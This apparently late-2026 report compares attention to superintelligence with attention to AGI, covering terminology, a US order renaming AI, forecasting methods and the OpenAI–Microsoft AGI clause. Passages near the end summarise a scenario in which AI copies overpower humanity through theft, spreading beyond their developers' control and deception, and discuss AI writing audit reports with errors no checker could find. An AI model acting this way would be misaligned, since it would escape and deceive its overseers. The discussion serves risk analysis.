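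Two much larger companies then adopted the word. Meta, the owner of Facebook, created Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025 and by July had publicly described its goal of "personal superintelligence" (EconoTimes, *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump's Order*, 2026). *Superintelligence, WTF* quotes Matt Britton's comment that the announcement was mostly a sign that Meta had fallen behind its competitors. In November, Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind with Legg and Demis Hassabis.

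During 2026 some of the industry's leaders said that AGI had already arrived. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, how long it would be before an AI could start a technology business and grow it to be worth $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He added that the business needn't stay that valuable, and later in the conversation he put the chance that 100,000 current AI agents could build Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a similar claim in September, on the release of GPT-6 Astra. Companies that say they have reached AGI need another name for their next goal, and several had already chosen "superintelligence".

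### The campaign for a ban

Opponents of the companies also adopted the word "superintelligence". In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a best-seller. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore stop companies from building one. Their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s.

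In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and control it, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's meaning.

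The institute's two texts illustrate the change in vocabulary. In 2023 it set its limit at systems more powerful than a particular model, and it described superhuman AI without using the word "superintelligence". Two and a half years later it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, not AGI.

The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should wait until it is proved safe and controllable, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. An advocacy group commissioned the poll. The questions explained the idea to people who may not have met it before, so the poll is much better evidence of what Americans think once they hear about superintelligence than of how many had already been thinking about it.

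### The renaming of AI in the United States

The largest increase in official use of the term "super intelligence" came from renaming AI and had little to do with superintelligence itself. In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

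The order gives the new name the existing legal meaning of AI. Giella reports that this covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. A satellite navigation system, the standard example of narrow AI, therefore appears to count as Super Intelligence under the US government's definition, since the driver sets a destination and the system recommends a route.

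Agencies have mostly complied, but not consistently. A State Department web page about Pax Silica, a project to secure the supply of AI hardware, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, and half of the twelve projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) found that the White House's own website still said "Lead the World in AI" three days after the order. But the order sets no date for the switch, and agencies don't have to rewrite old documents.

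Statutes, state laws and contracts also still use the term "AI". In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey warns companies that they may now have to use two sets of terms for the same systems. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.

The heads of several leading companies joined Trump at the White House and signed an accord on "Super Intelligence". Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reports that Huang corrected himself after saying "AI" and promised to "get good at this". Some company representatives told Lawler privately that they would say "SI" when dealing with the government, and others didn't expect the term to catch on elsewhere.

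The financial reports that followed in October support this. The Korean news report *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크* (문, 2026) found that Microsoft mentioned "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders but used "AI" when it announced its results. Elon Musk's SpaceX switched to "SI" in its quarterly report, while Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, stayed with "AI". The French technology site article *Qui utilise la terminologie « superintelligence » ?* concludes that companies other than Meta and Tesla kept "AI" in their earnings calls.

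Since September 2026, counting "super intelligence" in American government documents has mostly measured how closely agencies follow the order. For example, a federal web page about SI may be about a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. Word counts used to understate interest in superintelligence, but they will now overstate it, at least for the United States.

The order also asked Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" by 28 November. A definition that required AI to exceed human ability would be closer to the ordinary meaning, but it would exclude most of the systems that agencies now call "Super Intelligence".

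### Laws and lawmakers

Many AI laws avoid both "AGI" and "superintelligence". The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category based on the range of tasks a model can do, not on whether it does them better than people. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It doesn't use the word "superintelligence", but it requires the largest developers to assess the risk that a model could evade their control, a danger people usually associate with superintelligence.

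Superintelligence has nevertheless come up in Congress. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. The bill defined "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. That level of ability is roughly what most researchers call AGI, and the self-modification condition concerns danger more than intelligence.

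Some members of Congress want to keep the stricter meaning of "SI". Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, said on 1 December 2026 that from 2027 Congress would call AI "SI" only when it meant a model close to "the high bar of super intelligence". In the same week Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders treated advanced AI and superintelligence as different things that need different rules, a distinction that can't be made in the executive branch's new vocabulary.

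These examples show that superintelligence has reached national politics, but not whether lawmakers discuss it more or less than AGI. A useful count of bills and hearings would have to record what each speaker was describing, because that is no longer clear from the term used.

### What the public has heard

Lawler reports that when Trump signed the order, the polling company YouGov asked Americans which name was better for the technology. Of those polled, 53% chose "artificial intelligence" and 9% chose "super intelligence." The remaining 38% chose neither or had no opinion.

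This poll measures which label people prefer. Someone who has read Bostrom's book and worries about superintelligence would probably still choose "artificial intelligence", because a chatbot is not a superintelligence. An awareness poll would have to ask separately whether people had heard of AGI and of superintelligence, then ask them to explain each, since people can easily claim to recognise a word. Kahn thinks the public often blurs the two ideas together, which would make even honest answers hard to interpret.

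Public concern about superhuman machines may also be much older and more widespread than knowledge of either term. Films about computers that outwit and overthrow humanity have been popular for decades, and audiences could understand them without knowing the word "superintelligence".

### One word for very different systems

By December 2026 people were using "superintelligence" for systems that range from a route planner to something incomparably cleverer than any human being.

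| Who uses the word | What it covers | Must it exceed the best humans? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2026 | Any machine that predicts, recommends or decides in pursuit of goals people set | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Autonomous AI that at least matches people at most tasks and might escape control by modifying itself | No |
| Mowshowitz, 2026 | Includes AI that can take over all AI research | Only at AI research, if at all |
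| Patel, 2026 | AI that equals the best human expert in every field | No |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Alexandr Wang of Meta, 2026 | AI a thousand times smarter and more capable than humans in every field | Yes |

Patel's superintelligence is almost the same as Aguirre's "full AGI". A conversation about that system would count as a discussion of AGI under Aguirre's definition and of superintelligence under Patel's, but switching definitions would add no new discussion of what happens beyond the level of the best experts.

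Some uses of "superintelligence" have become narrower as well as less demanding. In 2025 Microsoft described its work on medical diagnosis as a path to "medical superintelligence", and Suleyman said he wanted systems that concentrate on particular problems. Such specialized systems fall outside Bostrom's definition.

Even within one company, "superintelligence" can have very different meanings. In October Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta aims to give everyone a personalised superintelligence, which sounds like a very good assistant. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. The two men probably mean different things, since otherwise Meta would be planning to give billions of people something that Wang doubts anyone can control.

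Some of this confusion is reasonable. Someone who expects developers to run the first AGI immediately as millions of fast copies would use the two words for almost the same moment. Musser reports that "AGI", once confined to technical papers, has also become vaguer.

### Where the lag remains in December 2026

Superintelligence still gets less attention than AGI in forecasting, the area with the best evidence. Large expert surveys and official reviews mostly cover only AI at or near human level. The gap has narrowed since 2025, but much of the new work concerns automated AI research or AI that equals top experts, and AI far beyond them remains a minor subject.

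AI companies now discuss superintelligence almost as much as AGI, at least when they describe what they are building. Campaigners for a ban discuss it more than AGI and have made it their main target. In the US executive branch, superintelligence has overtaken AGI only in wording, since an agency that replaces "AI" with "SI" throughout a report has not given superintelligence any more thought than before.

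No one knows how far attention to superintelligence lags behind attention to AGI in academic papers, searches, hearings and public awareness. The examples from Congress and the polls suggest that many people will discuss superintelligence when someone raises it, so the old claim that hardly anyone talks about it is out of date. The claim that far fewer people study it carefully is probably still true.

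## AGI is easier to define, test and forecast

Superintelligence would probably get less careful study than AGI even if nobody's career, income or politics depended on the subject. Researchers can compare an AGI with people, and their main forecasting methods use the human brain or human working time as a unit. Most of them expect AGI to come first, and some think it could have the most important consequences by itself. Several of these reasons have weakened as AI has approached human level.

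### The human yardstick

A tester can find out whether an AI is as good as a typical bookkeeper by giving both the same receipts and comparing their accounts with the correct ones. This works because someone knows the right answer or can recognise it. Nobody could write an answer key for work beyond every expert's ability. Suppose an AI recommends an interest rate that every central banker considers a mistake. It may understand the economy better than they do, or it may be wrong, and their judgement can't settle which.

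METR's tests are already approaching this difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks, which both require judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. People can grade such work as long as they are better at it than the models. If a model became better than people at judging philosophy, a test scored against human opinion would penalise it wherever it was right and the humans were wrong.

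Researchers can measure AI performance well past the human level on tasks where they can check the results against a proof checker, the rules of a game or later events. But a superintelligence has to excel at virtually all cognitive tasks, including many that only people can judge.

Testing for AGI isn't easy either. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data. Timing how long people take on tasks is also slow. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's work. More money would solve that problem, but nobody can hire an examiner more capable than every human to test for superintelligence.

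### Two forecasting questions

Forecasting websites need questions that an outsider can settle afterwards. One for AGI might be:

> Before 1 January 2030, will one AI system equal or beat the median adult on at least 90 out of 100 office tasks?

An independent panel could publish a list of 1,000 tasks, such as answering a complaint or planning an office move, and draw 100 of them by lot. A hundred adults, chosen to represent the working population, would each attempt all 100. The AI would get the same instructions, and graders would mark all the work without knowing who or what had produced it. If each task took half a day, the adults would need 5,000 working days in total, or about twenty years of one person's work, which a government or a large foundation could afford. People who objected to the choice of tasks or to the figure of 90 could still agree on the result.

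A matching question for superintelligence might be:

> Before 1 January 2040, will one AI system far exceed the best human on at least 90 out of 100 cognitive tasks?

The office tasks can't test for superintelligence, because no system can do far better than reconciling an invoice correctly. The panel needs harder tasks, such as designing a treatment for Alzheimer's disease or drafting a constitution for a divided country. It then has to find the best person in the world at each, and nobody knows who that is. It also has to define "far better" with a number, but there is no unit for measuring how much better one constitution is than another. The graders would also be less able than the system they were grading. They could wait for results instead, but it may take fifty years to see whether a constitution works.

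Genewein and colleagues compare the AI with a large group of people, which makes the margin clearer but the test impractical. Testing a single problem with a team of 20,000 experts, each paid $100,000 a year, would cost $20 billion over ten years. The team would have to start by 2030 to finish before the question closed, and its members would have to work using only what was known in 2010.

A version that is easier to settle could be whether AI will solve 20 out of 25 famous open problems in mathematics. A proof checker could verify the solutions, but a system might pass without being able to negotiate or count coffee mugs. Metaculus's question about superintelligence is broad, but it only requires the AI to equal the best humans, not surpass them. None of these versions is at once broad, demanding and easy to settle.

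This is a good reason for forecasting websites to ask more about AGI, but a weaker reason for researchers to neglect superintelligence, because the definition of AGI hasn't produced much agreement in practice. People still dispute whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, partly because nobody has run a test like the first one.

### From brain computation to a date

Many forecasting methods are also designed to predict when AI will reach human level. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky summarises hundreds of pages of reports that he describes as "focused almost entirely on forecasting one number", the year in which transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where Ajeya Cotra wrote the best known of these reports.

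In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) treats the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. Her central estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second. She assumes that an AI would be somewhat less efficient and need 10<sup>16</sup>. If it resembled the networks of 2020, a network running on that much computation would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

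The next step is to estimate the computation needed for training:

Training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>α</sup>

- *F* is the number of operations for each second of experience, about 10<sup>16</sup>. A second of experience is as much information as a person takes in during one second.
- *H* is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It is short for finishing a sentence and long for running a company.
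- *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and α are constants that describe how much more practice a larger model needs, so *KP*<sup>α</sup> is the number of horizons in the whole training run.

For example, if a model needs 10<sup>14</sup> horizons of 100 seconds each, training takes 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>2</sup> × 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>32</sup> operations and gives the model about 320 million years of experience. If each horizon lasted about a day, training would take roughly a thousand times as much computation. Cotra considered horizon lengths from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

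She used three ranges of horizon length and added three other ways of turning biology into a number. Epoch AI lists the weights she gave them:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
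| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are far too low | – | 10% |

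The last step is to estimate when a developer could afford that much computation. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Combining these trends with the weighted anchors gave a chance of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030 and 78% before 2100. She put the median at 2050.

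That date now looks too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her estimates with later data. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 300 billion times as many. With no slowdown, developers would reach that amount in about 2041 at 3.6-fold growth a year, or about 2031 at 10.7-fold. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

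The general approach has done rather well despite the wrong date. AI Futures points out that Kurzweil and Legg, who also reasoned from the brain's computing power, both predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.

But the method can't give a date for superintelligence, because every anchor is based on what it took to produce a human mind, and there is no superintelligent brain to measure. A forecaster could multiply the requirement, but would have to make up the multiplier, and the length of the gap would depend entirely on that number. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousand times as much computation would take about three more years, a million times about six, and a billion times about nine.

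Forecasters need another quantity to extrapolate if they want to predict beyond human level. In her November 2026 essay, Cotra used the pace of AI research instead of the brain. She wrote that if the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better, which nobody knows. Still, forecasters now have a method for predicting beyond human level.

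### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

The most influential trend in recent forecasts comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring an AI by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. Testers time skilled professionals on many tasks, mostly in software, then run the AI on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The AI's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. If an AI succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of thirty-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours.

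A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

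By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Extending that trend from 40 hours gives:

| Length of task for a person | When the trend reaches it |
|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Mid-2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Summer 2028 |
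| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | March 2030 |
| A thousand careers | March 2033 |

The first row is a meaningful forecast, with a much earlier date than METR's original trend, which put month-long tasks in 2030. The last row means very little, because nobody has ever worked on one task for 40,000 years and there is no human time to compare with the AI's. AI might still be improving rapidly in 2033, but this measure could not show it.

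The difficulty begins much earlier than that. METR (2026) released a suite of 228 tasks in January, and only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR has to estimate how long some tasks would take because no person has completed them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single point on it, though the check couldn't rule out bias from more capable people attempting the harder tasks.

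Longer tasks also differ in kind from shorter ones. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Most months-long jobs involve other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's designers asks what a three-year horizon would mean. The AI might be able to replace an employee who gets regular advice from a manager, or one who gets none, and the tests don't distinguish between these possibilities.

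Doublings of the time horizon are also not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the results for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

An AI that could do every task people can do, however long the task takes them, would have an infinite horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50%. AI Futures therefore expects the trend to shoot upwards at some finite date. This may help to forecast AGI, but the measure couldn't distinguish AGI from superintelligence, since both could have an infinite horizon. The forecast is fragile even before that point. According to METR's note, changing one assumption about how the trend bends can move AI Futures' date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

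By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon corresponded to full automation of coding, and they added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that full automation requires a rise in the speed-up from 2 times to 20 times. If the part above 1 doubles every five months, that takes about 21 months, until May 2028. A speed-up can keep rising to 100 or 1,000 times without any person having to attempt a longer task, so it works better than a horizon for forecasts beyond human level. But it measures only coding speed, not whether the AI could also run a hospital.

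### Uncertainty about what comes next

In most accounts AGI comes first, so a forecast of superintelligence has all the uncertainty of a forecast of AGI plus the uncertainty about the gap between them. If AGI could arrive at any time between 2028 and 2036, and the gap could last from one to ten years, superintelligence could arrive between 2029 and 2046, a range of seventeen years instead of eight. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, "uncertainty margins rapidly explode" and a median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

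In 2000 this was an excellent reason to concentrate on AGI, because its date was uncertain by decades, but it is a much weaker reason now. For someone who thinks AGI has already arrived, or will within a year, nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about the time between AGI and superintelligence, and another AGI forecast would do little to reduce it. A wide range of possible dates is also no reason to expect a late one.

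### Whether AGI is enough

AGI might deserve most of the attention if it could do most of what people fear or hope for from superintelligence. Karnofsky argued in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that human-level AIs could overpower humanity through numbers alone. The computers that trained the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. If the copies worked together against people, they could steal or earn money, spread to computers outside their developers' control, and use payment or deception to get humans to do physical work. His argument concerns their ability to defeat humanity, which is separate from whether they would try.

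Such a number follows from Cotra's figures. One copy running at 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second performs about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a year. The compute for a training run of 10<sup>32</sup> operations could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year.

The result depends on training taking far more computation than running the finished model. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first automated researcher takes only 10<sup>28</sup> operations. If each copy still needed 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, the same computers could run about 32,000 copies for a year, no more than a large company's workforce. The number could be higher, because developers own more computers than they use for one training run and each copy may need less computation. But if it grew tenfold a year from 32,000, it would take three years to reach tens of millions. If the gap between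 AGI and superintelligence were short, superintelligence might arrive before there were enough human-level AIs for Karnofsky's scenario.

His argument is stronger as a warning that AGI could be dangerous than as a reason to stop at AGI, because millions of fast, well-coordinated copies of an AGI might already count as a superintelligence.

The case is stronger for effects on work. An employer who can buy adequate bookkeeping for a few pounds a month doesn't need an AI that surpasses the world's best accountant. Genewein and colleagues think that today's AI could bring about "cognitive industrialization", in which automated mental work becomes cheap and its suppliers interchangeable, even if the best models stop improving. They cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year or faster. At those rates, a $1,000 job would cost between $1 and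 $8 after three years. Some tasks would still need people, which would limit the economic gains. A labour ministry therefore has good reason to concentrate on AGI or less capable AI, but a body responsible for keeping AI under human control does not, because its task gets harder as AI becomes more capable.

### When people can no longer check the work

Many methods for making AI safe rely on people to notice bad behaviour, which is why OpenAI's Superalignment team looked for other ways to control AI much smarter than people. A person can read an audit report written by a human-level AI, follow the reasoning and spot a false entry, but a much more capable AI could write a report whose errors no auditor would find.

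Even at AGI, the volume of work could make checking a problem. A thousand copies of an AGI working at ten times human speed would do as much as 10,000 people. If checking took a tenth as long as doing the work, the developer would need 1,000 full-time checkers to read everything, or 100 to read a random tenth. That is feasible, and random checks work well if the checkers can recognise a bad report, but once they can't, hiring more of them wouldn't help.

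So a safety plan that ends at AGI covers only the stage when checking still works. That may be a reasonable start, since people could use this stage to develop methods for the next, though how much they could do depends on how long it lasts.

### Planning for a gap of one year or ten

With ten years between AGI and superintelligence, a government could watch what AGI does before deciding most things. With one year, it would have to decide most of them beforehand:

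| Preparation | Ten-year gap | One-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to supervise AI that people can't check | Develop them with AGI's help and test them on systems that people can still check | Have them working before AGI arrives |
| Laws and treaties | Write them after seeing the first problems | Pass them in advance, with powers that take effect at an agreed trigger |
| Measuring progress | Yearly reports may be enough | Track it continuously |
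| Workers who lose their jobs | Offer retraining that lasts several years | Pay them an income, since the new jobs may disappear before the courses end |

Sarma and colleagues also conclude that yearly assessments would be too slow if capabilities rose quickly in the late 2020s. They recommend concrete triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI systems that do more than half of AI research. METR's trend would reach three-week tasks in about May 2027, though only at a 50% success rate. These triggers are more useful than the arrival of AGI because people could agree on whether AI had met them. The second also measures how much AI contributes to AI research, a feedback that could make the time between AGI and superintelligence short.

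Nobody knows whether governments should plan for one year or ten between AGI and superintelligence. Planning for one year would waste some money if the gap turned out to be ten, and some early rules would turn out badly because their authors had never seen an AGI. But a government that planned for ten years would have no plan for superintelligence if it arrived after one. The order of preparations should depend on how long each takes. Income support might be ready within months of the first layoffs, but a treaty with inspectors could take three years to negotiate and staff. A government that gives a one-year gap even a 20% chance would therefore have to start on the treaty at least two years before AGI.

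## Reputation, money and politics

People consider their colleagues, employers and voters when they choose subjects, so the difficulty of measuring superintelligence can't fully explain why it has had less attention than AGI. The evidence for these social explanations is uneven. Researchers have given first-hand accounts of the risk to their reputations, and contracts and company documents show how much money the term "AGI" was worth. Explanations based on politicians' short terms or a failure of imagination are mostly conjecture.

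### A subject for cranks

In the 1990s it was risky for a researcher to talk even about human-level machines. Goertzel told Musser that people "thought you were a nutcase" if you discussed building real thinking machines. By then AI had disappointed its funders more than once, and many academics avoided the term "AI".

Bostrom has said much the same about superintelligence. In a New Yorker profile, *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), he said the subject had traditionally belonged to cranks, science fiction and the popular press. He thought academics had done so little serious work on it partly because they did not want to be associated with "flaky, crackpot type of things". Goertzel's testimony is stronger because he was describing how people had treated him, while Bostrom was guessing at other people's motives.

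Many researchers thought superintelligence was too far away to be worth their time. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who was elected president of the main professional association for AI researchers in 2007, organised a meeting at Asilomar in California on the long-term consequences of AI. Most of those present were sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, one of the organisers, remembered the mood as "This is interesting, but it's all academic". David McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term questions, was more worried, and was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years. The group still concluded that near-term problems deserved more attention.

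This disbelief is hard to separate from the stigma. If nearly everyone in a field thinks an event is centuries away, anyone who worries about it looks foolish. People who want to be taken seriously then avoid the subject, so their colleagues don't hear good arguments that the event might be closer. Money helped to change this. When Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety in 2015, academics applied for grants instead of mocking him.

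The stigma applied to AGI too, so it can't by itself explain why AGI got further ahead. Researchers whose colleagues already suspected them of being cranks may have been reluctant to add an even stranger claim, but neither Goertzel nor Bostrom says he held back for this reason.

In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), Mowshowitz says he has mostly stopped discussing the most extreme things a superintelligence might do, such as designing self-replicating machines by simulation alone. He still thinks they are rather likely, but the claims are hard to justify, and he expects opponents to use them to dismiss both him and the rest of his argument. He now argues from abilities that people already have, which he thinks are enough to make his case. He still uses the word "superintelligence".

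There seems to be no comparable account from an official who avoided the word. By 2023 some heads of government were discussing the idea in public. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) notes that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI, and that President Biden had described an Oval Office meeting about whether AI could overtake human thinking. The subject had also come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council.

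In the US executive branch, officials now probably risk more by avoiding the word "superintelligence" than by using it. According to Giella, Trump has said that anyone who doesn't use the term "Super Intelligence" is "the enemy".

### The AGI clause

The financial importance of AGI is much better documented. OpenAI's 2018 charter mentions AGI twelve times and never mentions superintelligence. In it, the company commits to making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The charter has no equivalent promise for anything beyond AGI.

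AGI then acquired a legal meaning. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power and planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft in return. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through its revisions:

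| Date | How the companies would know that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI would decide; its charter described AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023 | OpenAI's systems would be able to earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total | The same rights |
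| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it, and an independent panel of experts would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to confidential research methods (until 2030 at the latest) |
| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

The 2023 definition was secret until The Information, a technology news site, reported it in December 2024. The definition had little to do with intelligence. A program that could only sell advertising might have qualified if it was profitable enough.

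OpenAI's power to declare AGI gave it leverage over Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. The October 2025 agreement reduced that risk by bringing in the panel and by letting Microsoft keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft would still receive a share of revenue until the panel verified AGI. A great deal of money therefore depended on the panel's verdict, while no similar sum depended on whether an AI was a superintelligence. If Microsoft's share had been a hypothetical $5 billion a year, a verdict in 2028 instead of 2030 would have saved OpenAI $10 billion.

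The clause may also have discouraged careful discussion of AGI. According to eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which quotes Wired, OpenAI had nearly finished a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". Several anonymous sources told Wired that people inside the company cited the Microsoft partnership as one reason to hold it back. A paper with specific claims about future capabilities might have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI when it wanted to. OpenAI also had a five-level scale of progress that became public in July 2024. Its top level was AI that could do the work of an organisation, so Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence belonged.

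These documents prove that AGI had legal consequences and superintelligence had none, but not that the clause caused AGI to get more attention. The clause probably gave lawyers, investors and financial journalists a reason to care about AGI. It can't explain why researchers chose the word, because DeepMind and OpenAI had both made AGI their goal years before the agreement with Microsoft.

The end of the clause is a weak test. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that the clause was dead. The day before the announcement, OpenAI had published a new statement of its aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which mentions AGI only twice and warns that a few companies might control superintelligence. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just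 changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, notes that the promise to help a rival was also gone. She also quotes a blog post in which Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things".

When Greg Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, nobody's revenue depended any longer on whether he was right. The timing fits the idea that the clause had made executives careful, but GPT-6 Astra was also much better than earlier models, and that alone is enough to explain it.

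### What superintelligence is worth

Companies also have a reason to talk about superintelligence, because they can promise investors more from it than from AGI. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, joined Trump and Altman to announce Stargate, a plan to build data centres. In a speech quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), he said that AGI was coming very soon but was "not the goal". He said the goal was superintelligence, which would solve problems that people had never imagined solving.

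In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that such promises justify enormous valuations for companies that have not shown they can support themselves. He suggests that investors may stop applying the usual tests if a company is building humanity's last invention. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) compares the promises he hears in Washington with those made for fusion energy, where utopia is always one round of investment away. The word "superintelligence" may also help with hiring. O'Sullivan says that OpenAI recruited staff with talk of saving humanity, and that young researchers turn towards superintelligence because they see that it brings money and prestige.

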